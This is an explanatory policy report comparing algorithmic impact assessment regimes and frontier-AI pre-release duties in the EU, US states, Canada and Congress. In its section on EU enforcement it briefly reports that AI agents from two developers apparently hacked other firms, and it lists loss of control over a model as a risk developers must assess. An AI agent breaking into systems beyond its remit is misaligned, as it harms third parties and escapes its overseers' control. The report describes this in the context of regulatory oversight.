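# Algorithmic impact assessment before deployment: what public-sector and platform rules offer for frontier AI models

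## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and where it is required

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented examination of an automated system's likely effects on people. The organization that builds or runs the system carries it out, ideally before the system goes live. Canada added the requirement to its rules for federal departments in 2019. The Netherlands and the United States have since developed versions for their own agencies, and since 2023 the European Union has required a similar assessment from the largest online platforms. Nearly all of these rules were developed for systems with a fairly specific purpose, such as screening permit applications or ranking posts in a feed. Frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have no single purpose. Whether a mandatory assessment before release would work for them depends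 a good deal on how much these earlier rules rely on knowing what a system will be used for.

### A benefits office as an example

Canadian rules would require a welfare agency to assess software that reads housing benefit applications and recommends approval or denial, even if a caseworker makes every final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists a nearly identical system as an example of what the rules cover. The rules do not cover a filter that rejects applicants below a minimum age of 18 set by regulation, because the filter applies a fixed rule and does not replace anyone's judgment.

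The agency's assessors would describe the decision, what the software contributes to it, who the applicants are and what data the software uses. They would then assess what happens to a family that the system wrongly steers towards refusal, how long the damage lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Finally, they would list the measures the agency plans to take in response, such as training caseworkers, checking for bias and providing a route of appeal.

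In an audit, unlike an impact assessment, someone from outside checks the assessment itself or checks whether the agency has followed a rule. For example, an auditor might draw a thousand past applications and see whether refusals fall across groups of applicants as the agency said they would. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence* identifies the third party's involvement as the main difference. That is a decent first approximation, though outside firms also carry out many impact assessments, especially on human rights. The two also differ in scope. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) cites a complaint from the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK that people often mistake algorithm auditing for impact assessment. An auditor examines how a system functions and whether its owner has described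 it accurately, which is narrower than examining what the system does to people.

A model evaluation is narrower still. Testers give the software set tasks and measure how well it does them, such as how often it misreads a payslip. The results belong in an AIA but cannot replace one, because a system can do just as much harm by working perfectly as by failing to work as specified. *Assembling Accountability*, a longer Data & Society report by the same research team, calls this the specification dilemma and uses facial recognition as its example. A false match can put an innocent person in jail, but a flawless system can also scare people away from a demonstration, and no accuracy score would detect that harm.

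A welfare agency that completes an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) then decides for itself whether to switch the software on, unless another rule intervenes. The AIA alone neither authorises nor prohibits the software's use. Under product licensing, by contrast, a company cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has read the trial data and approved the sale.

### Who does what

The Data & Society team borrows its idea of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens. An "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", which can ask questions, pass judgment and ensure that the actor faces consequences. In 2016, for example, the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a large mixed-use development. City planners hired a consultancy to estimate the project's costs and revenue for the city, the city published the report on its website, and the council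 considered it. The property developer was the actor, the council was the forum and the consultancy was the assessor. Residents would be affected by the decision, but their only remedy for a bad one was the next election.

AIA regimes usually give two of these roles to the same body. The welfare agency is both the actor and the assessor of its own system. A reviewer, perhaps a university statistician, may read the draft. A central ministry or a regulator receives the finished report, and may or may not have the power to demand changes. The system acts on the applicants, who often have not been consulted. Data & Society argues that a company that answers only to itself has no forum, so voluntary audits and transparency pledges, however useful, do not amount to accountability.

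### Where the idea came from

Impact assessment began with the environment. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to study the consequences of a project beforehand. Over the following decades, litigation and scholarship expanded those consequences to include traffic, archaeological sites and which communities had borne the damage in the past. Privacy assessments came next. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, US agencies must assess and publish how a new system handles personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended the duty to private companies. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and it must consult the regulator only if the risk is still high afterwards.

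Legal scholars call this arrangement co-regulation. The legislator sets the goals and procedure, and the regulated body does the analysis. In *Normative Considerations on Impact Assessments in EU Digital Policy*, Chiara and Galli identify a weakness in how this has worked under the GDPR. The regulation covers rights and freedoms in general, but widely used templates, such as the French data protection authority's, mostly deal with privacy and data security. An agency could complete such a template faithfully and learn little about whether its software wrongly denies people housing. This gap is a good part of the case for a separate instrument for algorithms.

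The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed the "algorithmic impact assessment" in 2018. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the proposal aimed to help communities test the claims people make for automated systems and decide where, "or if", their use is appropriate. Canadian officials were already working on something similar and had begun drafting their directive in October 2017.

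By 2021 the label covered so many different things that Watkins and colleagues went back to five older kinds of assessment (environmental, fiscal, human rights, privacy and data protection) to see what they had in common. They found ten components:

1. **Sources of legitimacy**: the law or accepted norm that gives the assessment force.
2. **Actors and forum**: the bodies that design and run the system, and the body that can hold them to account and demand changes.
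3. **Catalyzing event**: whatever triggers the assessment, from a legal duty to a scandal.
4. **Time frame**: the period for doing the work, usually before launch, sometimes afterwards as an inquest.
5. **Public access**: how much of the process and the paperwork outsiders can see.
6. **Public consultation**: whom the assessors ask, and how.
7. **Method**: the techniques for foreseeing how the system will behave in real use.
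8. **Assessors**: the people who do the work, and how independent they are of both actor and forum.
9. **Impacts**: the measurable things that stand in for harms.
10. **Harms and redress**: what people actually suffer, and how they get it put right.

The distinction between the last two components, impacts and harms, is the most useful part of the list. In a hiring system, unequal error rates for men and women are an impact, and the harm is losing a job unfairly. Institutions can act only on what they can measure, so they measure impacts, which can then stop reflecting the harms. A welfare agency might bring the gap in refusal rates between two groups within tolerance and never learn that the families it still wrongly refuses are losing their homes. Data & Society judged in 2021 that no algorithmic impact assessment then in existence or under discussion dealt adequately with all ten components.

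### Public administration

Canada has the longest-running scheme. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for the federal government, launched the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and compliance became compulsory in April 2020. The board has since amended the directive three times, most recently in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive applies to roughly 97 institutions and to any system, including simple rule-based software, that makes or supports an administrative decision in place of human judgment. It excludes the national tax agency, as well as research and test systems whose results do not affect real clients.

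The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The answers place a system in one of four impact levels, with heavier duties at the higher ones. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and they publish the second version. At the higher levels, outside experts also review the system, and the government issued a *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* for these reviews in January 2025. These requirements bind departments through an order from the centre of government, not an act of parliament, and they place no duty on a private company that uses the same software for its own customers.

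The Netherlands took a different approach, based on discussion. Utrecht University developed the Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms, known by its Dutch initials IAMA, for the Interior Ministry in 2021. Over several sessions, a team that includes a lawyer and at least two people who understand the technology discusses a set of questions: why the agency wants the algorithm, what goes into it, how staff will use it, and which fundamental rights it affects. The ministry released a shorter version in February 2026, and Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes it as a tool for dialogue and explicitly not a checklist.

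It is also still voluntary, although the lower house of parliament adopted a motion to make it compulsory. The motion, introduced by Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz in March 2022, asked the government to require the assessment before any use of algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to publish the results where possible. Nearly four years later, the responsible state secretary told the senate in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2025) that the ministry recommends the assessment, is exploring a more binding form for certain types of algorithm, and would report back before the end of 2026.

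The assessments agencies produce under this arrangement vary a lot in quality. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) examined ten completed assessments for the ministry. In four, the agency had answered nearly every question fully and with reasons; the other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers. Only five of the dozens of organisations the ministry invited sent documents, so the sample probably overstates the general quality. These organisations also reported that the sessions had started an ethical conversation that had hardly taken place before, a benefit that scoring the documents does not capture.

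Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) note in the guidance to the new version, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, that a good assessment needs a clearly defined purpose, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the algorithm serves it. For general-purpose AI, they advise agencies to write down concrete uses first and assess those, while watching for other uses of the model. This advice is sensible for a municipality with a chatbot, but harder to follow for a developer about to release a frontier model to the whole world.

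An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) governs how US federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. Agencies had 365 days to adopt minimum practices for such uses, including an impact assessment and testing before deployment, or stop using the AI. Small, short pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Much of this carries over from a Biden administration memorandum of March 2024, so the duty has survived a change of government that ended much other AI policy.

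Compliance has been uneven. When the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, while the Department of Energy relabelled its two as not high-impact, which exempted them from the rules. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice had not published updated inventories.

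The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment, required by Article 27 of the AI Act. Deployers, the bodies that put a system to a particular use, must carry it out, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The duty covers public bodies such as our welfare agency, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe where, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong. It must then notify the national market surveillance authority.

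The Article 27 duty does not apply yet, however, so the EU is not currently a working example of compulsory rights assessment for AI. The duty was to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, moved the obligations for this class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment also makes greater allowances in Article 27.

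### Platforms

The second group of rules applies to private companies, and its EU duty is in force. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The DSA's term is "systemic risk assessment", but Chiara and Galli class it with the other impact assessments, and it has most of the same parts.

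Article 34 requires a company to assess how its service contributes to four kinds of social harm: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, including gender-based violence. It must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the company's expense. Article 40 lets regulators demand data and gives vetted researchers a way to obtain it. Article 42 requires the company to publish its assessment and the audit report, without confidential passages. The first companies became subject to these duties at the end of August 2023.

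The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and of harm to children, and to repeat the assessment before any significant change to their design. The regulator Ofcom enforces the Act.

| Regime | Who must assess | When | Who checks | What the public sees | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | At the start of design and again before launch | Peer reviewers at higher impact levels; the Treasury Board's secretariat oversees compliance | The final assessment | Binding on departments since April 2020 |
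| Netherlands, IAMA | Public bodies that choose to | Ideally before use | No fixed outside reviewer | Whatever the agency chooses to publish | Voluntary; ministry weighing a binding form |
| United States, OMB memorandum | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Before deployment; existing uses by April 2026 | An independent reviewer, before the agency accepts the risk | A yearly inventory of AI uses, plus waivers | Binding on agencies; compliance uneven |
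| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use | Market surveillance authority receives the results | For public bodies, a summary in an EU database, under the Act as first adopted | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Yearly, and before critical new features | Independent auditors and the European Commission | Assessment and audit reports, with redactions | In force since August 2023 |

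The regimes differ on nearly every column, but whoever designs one has to settle the same matters, in roughly this order:

1. which systems need an assessment, and at what point in their development;
2. how to rate the risk, so that effort goes where it matters;
3. what evidence the assessors must gather, and whom they must consult;
4. who outside the organisation checks the work;
5. what goes into the report, and how much of it the public can read;
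6. who decides on release, and whether a bad assessment can stop it;
7. when the organisation must do the work again, and what happens if it never does.

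## What developers must already file before releasing a frontier model

A company preparing to release a frontier model already has to produce several documents. Under EU law, it must assess the model's large-scale risks and report on them to a regulator. In California, it must publish a report on the model no later than the day of release, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier law, which requires yearly independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, a draft bill from Anthropic and a set of promises to the White House are not legally binding. A government that required a full impact assessment of frontier models would be adding to this existing paperwork.

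### The EU code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Unlike in the Digital Services Act, "systemic risk" here means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold common in US laws. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

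The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting said in an accompanying statement that they had written it with only 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or add tests based on capability.

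Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the Act by other means. Even full adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its statement of objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The law therefore requires an assessment, but companies choose whether to follow the procedure below. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Both remain subject to the Act.

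A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework that covers its models in general. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, which safeguards each level of risk would require, and who in the company is responsible. It must also include a forecast of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. This forecast is an unusual requirement. A Canadian department, for example, has to assess its current system but doesn't have to predict future ones.

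The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release, and no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that the model falls into the systemic-risk class. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The company reviews the framework at least once a year.

During development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or before more staff get access. The full assessment is due before release and has three parts under the code: identification, analysis and acceptance.

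**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for other risks in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

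The code considerably narrows the wider search, which otherwise sounds much like an AIA. Suppose the welfare agency's software ran on a frontier model. Discrimination is among the examples the developer must consider when listing possible risks. To count as systemic, though, a risk should be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A bias against certain applicants could fail the first condition if older, weaker models share it, however many families it harmed. The developer makes that judgment, and the agency may never learn of it.

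The developer then studies each risk on its list. For cyberattacks, it might review past incidents, have the model try to break into a test network, and work out what else an attacker would need to do serious damage. From this it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The code calls for "state-of-the-art" methods throughout and requires some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks will miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. The developer also gives outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and continues monitoring after release.

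The estimate can take almost any form. A developer may rate a risk "moderate", place it on a grid of likelihood and impact, or give ranges for its probability and for the damage in euros.

For each of the four compulsory risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer compares its findings with these tiers and leaves a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, improvements after testing, and users who get around the safeguards.

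If the risk is acceptable, the developer may go ahead. If not, it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This is stricter than an AIA, which does not by itself stop a release. However, the company that wants to release the model also writes and applies the criteria.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it decided to release the model and setting out the assessment behind that decision. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

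The report can also arrive late. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to justify the release and describe any major change in the overall risks, but it can leave out the test results. For a model released on Monday 1 March 2027, the dates would work out like this:

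| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Last day to approve the framework |
| 22 February | Last day to send it to the AI Office, if approved on the 15th |
| 1 March | Full Model Report, or an interim one with the reasons for release |
| 22 March | Full Model Report, if the developer used the extension |

The AI Office could thus receive the framework one week before release and first see the test results three weeks after release. If an official then found a serious gap in the report, millions of people could already have been using the model for three weeks.

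Developers of the most capable models normally update the report every six months, or earlier if something undermines the original reasoning. A developer has to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercially sensitive material from it.

Developers face fewer requirements for a model that resembles one already assessed. If the new model scores no better than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains, and raises no materially different risk scenarios, the developer can treat it as "similarly safe or safer". The developer then need not publish a summary, send six-monthly updates or give outside evaluators free access after release. This makes sense for a cheaper version of an existing model, but it depends on the first assessment having been right.

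### What changed on 2 August 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The AI Office had no formal power to enforce the duties until August 2026.

WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the EU AI Office's new powers to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines. These powers apply even to developers that never signed the code of practice. They also cover the lighter duties that apply to every developer of general-purpose models. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's announcement, describes these duties as keeping documentation,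 adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

The office used the powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not yet published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with it.

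In the autumn, Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, and added that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. By late November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The dispute matters for pre-release assessment because the code ties its full assessment to the moment a model goes on the market, and an agent can do damage earlier, during a company's own testing.

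### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

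A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. Like its EU counterpart, this document covers all the company's frontier models. Large and smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers can publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part.

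California's rules also cover models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the only risk assessment that the law requires developers to send routinely to an official. The company publishes its framework and transparency report on its website, with redactions where it can justify them. In the EU, the regulator receives the full report and the public may get a summary.

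The two regimes also cover different harms. Under California's law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU list includes mass manipulation of voters, which would not normally meet this test. A model that led welfare agencies to wrongly refuse housing benefit to 10,000 families, one application at a time, would not meet it either.

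New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on terms that brought it close to California's law. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires the same two main documents, a standing framework and a report on each model at release. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it yet.

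Illinois's law requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement California's law lacks. An annual audit can help determine whether a company follows its own rules, but it may not coincide with a release, and a company could release several models between audits.

### A bill in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also take on the duties of the tiers below.

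| Tier | Threshold | Documents it adds | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Public transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | Before or at release |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Public framework; outside audit of compliance with it; summary of risks from internal use; registration statement | Framework and first audit a year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later; then an audit and a registration every year, and a summary normally every three months |
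| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Report by a licensed verification organisation on whether the developer's risk controls are adequate | At least every six months |

The bill's spending test improves on California's $500 million revenue threshold because a laboratory can raise billions and train a frontier model while selling almost nothing. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in development spending over three years would count as small under California's test but large under the bill.

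Developers in the lowest tier must include in their transparency reports any catastrophic risk assessments made under their frameworks, but they are not required to have a framework. A small company with a very capable model could therefore publish a complete report that contains no risk assessment.

Only the transparency report is due at release. The audits and verification reports follow a separate schedule, although the Commerce Department official in charge could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification. The bill would also extend the verification reports to internal use and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

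LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the bill since its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a combined package. Trahan's office told the same outlet that the legislation would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control.

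Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would probably have to introduce a new one. The tiers and dollar figures above are best read as a guide to what Congress may consider next year.

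### A company's draft and a White House pledge

Anthropic published its own draft bill in October 2026. Frontier developers know a lot about what assessment involves, so the draft may well influence legislation. But it creates no duties for anyone, including Anthropic, unless Congress passes it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first audits will probably be hard to compare.

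The accord covers Meta, which did not join the EU code. But it is voluntary, so regulators cannot use it to demand documents and courts cannot enforce it.

### What is left to the developer

A developer that follows all the rules now in force will have published its framework, tested its model for severe risks and explained why it decided to release the model. Comparing two such developers will still be hard, because the rules do not settle how to test.

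The EU code requires risk tiers to be measurable but does not supply the measurements. Two companies could both satisfy it and report that their new models are below their thresholds for dangerous cyber ability, even if one set its threshold at breaking into a small company's network without help and the other at disabling a power grid. The code's "state of the art" standard means the forefront of research, beyond accepted practice. That keeps the duty from going out of date but leaves each company to pick its own tests. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and those could include common methods.

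The rules on format are nearly as loose. California's law lists topics for the transparency report without prescribing a form. The EU code's Transparency chapter has a standard form for technical facts such as a model's size, training data and energy use, but its Safety and Security chapter has none for the risk assessment. The code also lets a company cover several models in one report. The FRONTIER Act would require machine-readable reports and allow the Commerce Department to prescribe formats.

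Under every rule now in force, the developer decides whether to release a model, though the AI Office can intervene afterwards. There is also no agreed standard for acceptable risk. The EU code has each company define its own. The proposed FRONTIER Act defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it provides no method for weighing faster drug research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. A licensed verifier would have to propose its own method.

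Canada's questionnaire is much cruder than a frontier laboratory's tests, but two departments that give the same answers get the same impact level and the same duties. Frontier developers have no shared scale, so two of them could reach opposite decisions from identical test results.

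## Deciding which systems must be assessed, and when

Every assessment duty needs a trigger, a fact that obliges a particular organisation to assess a particular system. Under Canada's directive, the trigger is a decision about a person. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires assessments on a set schedule and when risky features are launched. Under frontier laws, the trigger depends on the computing power used to train a model, the size of its developer, and whether the model is new or substantially modified. If the trigger isn't met, none of the later steps follow, so a badly chosen trigger can make an otherwise good law ineffective.

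### Canada: a decision about a person

A Canadian department has to assess a system that passes five tests, which the Government of Canada explains in its guide to the directive's scope:

1. An institution under the directive uses the system.
2. The institution developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
3. It plays some part in an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.
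4. It replaces or assists human judgment.
5. It is in live use, or soon will be.

The third test largely determines which systems must be assessed, and it is broad. Administrative decisions include granting a permit, admitting someone to the country, appointing a civil servant, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The person affected can be a foreigner living abroad, a business or a federal employee. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in 2023 extended the directive to the government's internal services. Software that screens job applicants is therefore in scope, along with software that screens benefit claims.

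Canada's rule covers software that only informs an officer's decision. A department must assess a language model that summarises an applicant's file for the officer who will rule on eligibility, but not the same model when it summarises a news article for the officer's colleagues. The rule also covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, but not one that points visitors to the right government website. Because the rule applies to a specific use, a department never has to work out everything that a general-purpose model might do.

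The fifth test distinguishes experiments from use on open cases. Our welfare agency could run its software on last year's closed housing applications and check how often it agreed with the caseworkers, without having to do an assessment. It would need one once it tried the software on 50 families whose claims were still open, because even in a small pilot a family could lose its housing benefit. The government exempts experiments to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging departments from exploring new technology.

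The timing is sensible too, because the first of the two assessments comes while the system is still easy to change, and its result determines which safeguards and consultations the department will need. In the second, the department checks that its answers describe the system it built. After that it must update the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The guide's examples of significant changes include better analytical abilities, a different group of clients, and use for another service, including by another department. Security patches, routine maintenance and a move to cloud hosting do not count, and neither does retraining that leaves the system working much as before.

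Some systems don't need an assessment. A system from before April 2020 is exempt unless someone significantly changes it. National security systems are also formally exempt, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as secrecy allows. The requirement also misses harm that doesn't result from a decision about a particular person. For example, Canada's public health agency once analysed public social media posts for warning signs of suicide, a project it later dropped. Such a system could unsettle many people without deciding anyone's claim, and would probably not have needed an assessment.

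### How many assessments Canada has published

Joanna Redden, a professor at Western University, spent two years building a database of automated tools in Canadian government from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. By April 2024 it held 303 tools, 95% of them in federal agencies. The government's public register of assessments had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. In The Conversation, the researchers behind the database cited the 18 entries as evidence of how little Canadians knew about their government's use of AI.

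The Treasury Board replied that the directive covers only AI "with direct impact on individuals or businesses", and that many federal applications do not fall into this category. This is true of many tools in the database, such as software that spots marine mammals in aerial photographs. The national tax agency, which uses AI to predict how courts will rule, is exempt altogether. The database also includes pilots that ended long ago and others whose outcome Redden could not establish. For these reasons, 18 out of 303 should not be treated as a compliance rate of 6%.

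Canada had published 22 algorithmic impact assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department, according to Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. The Government of Canada has since published assessments of a border agency programme for remote reporting (November 2024), facial recognition for passports (August 2025) and a virtual assistant for handling public servants' pay cases (*GC HR and Pay*, March 2026). The total is therefore at least 25, unless departments have withdrawn some.

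The government's AI register, launched in November 2025, now offers a better comparison. It lists 409 systems, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of them were in production. That makes about 160 systems in live use, or roughly six for each of those 25 assessments. Again, many of the 160 will be properly out of scope. The study classes 86% of all the registered systems as internal, but that label alone doesn't show that a system is out of scope, because it describes who operates the software and not whom it affects. One entry is a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing employers' applications to hire foreign workers. Only officials see its output, yet by the government's own guide it looks like a clear case for assessment.

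The Treasury Board's explanation could account for most of the gap or for rather little of it, and an outsider cannot tell which. As it stood in 2023, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to publish their finished assessments, but not a decision that a system needed none. Each department makes that decision itself, in private, and Kaye reports that it does not have to consult the Treasury Board's specialists.

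The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, listed the directive's scope and the timing of publication among its challenges. The 2023 amendments then widened the scope to internal services and required departments to publish the assessment before launch, but departments still decide whether the directive covers a system. American agencies have the same freedom, as the Department of Energy's relabelling showed.

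A frontier law could close this gap with little effort by requiring developers to file a short, signed explanation for every model they decide not to assess. The regulator could then review these explanations for bad reasons instead of searching for models it has never heard of.

### Platforms: the calendar and the critical feature

One advantage of the DSA's yearly assessment over Canada's trigger is that it begins even if nobody has noticed a change. Hundreds of small adjustments to its feed can change a platform a great deal in a year, even if none seemed worth assessing by itself, and a yearly assessment catches their combined effect.

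The DSA also requires an assessment before the launch of any feature likely to have a "critical impact", because later assessments would catch its risks only after launch. The best-known test of this rule is TikTok Lite, which TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024 with a programme that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. Rewarding people for watching could clearly encourage compulsive use, especially by children, but TikTok had not assessed the programme beforehand. The European Commission opened proceedings, and TikTok suspended the programme within weeks and later committed to withdrawing it from the EU permanently.

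Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, cites the episode as a warning to platforms that overlook this step. The outcome was also about as good as it can be when a platform misses a trigger for assessment, because the feature was public, so the regulator could see it, and TikTok could switch it off. A developer can similarly withdraw a frontier model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) thousands of people have already downloaded.

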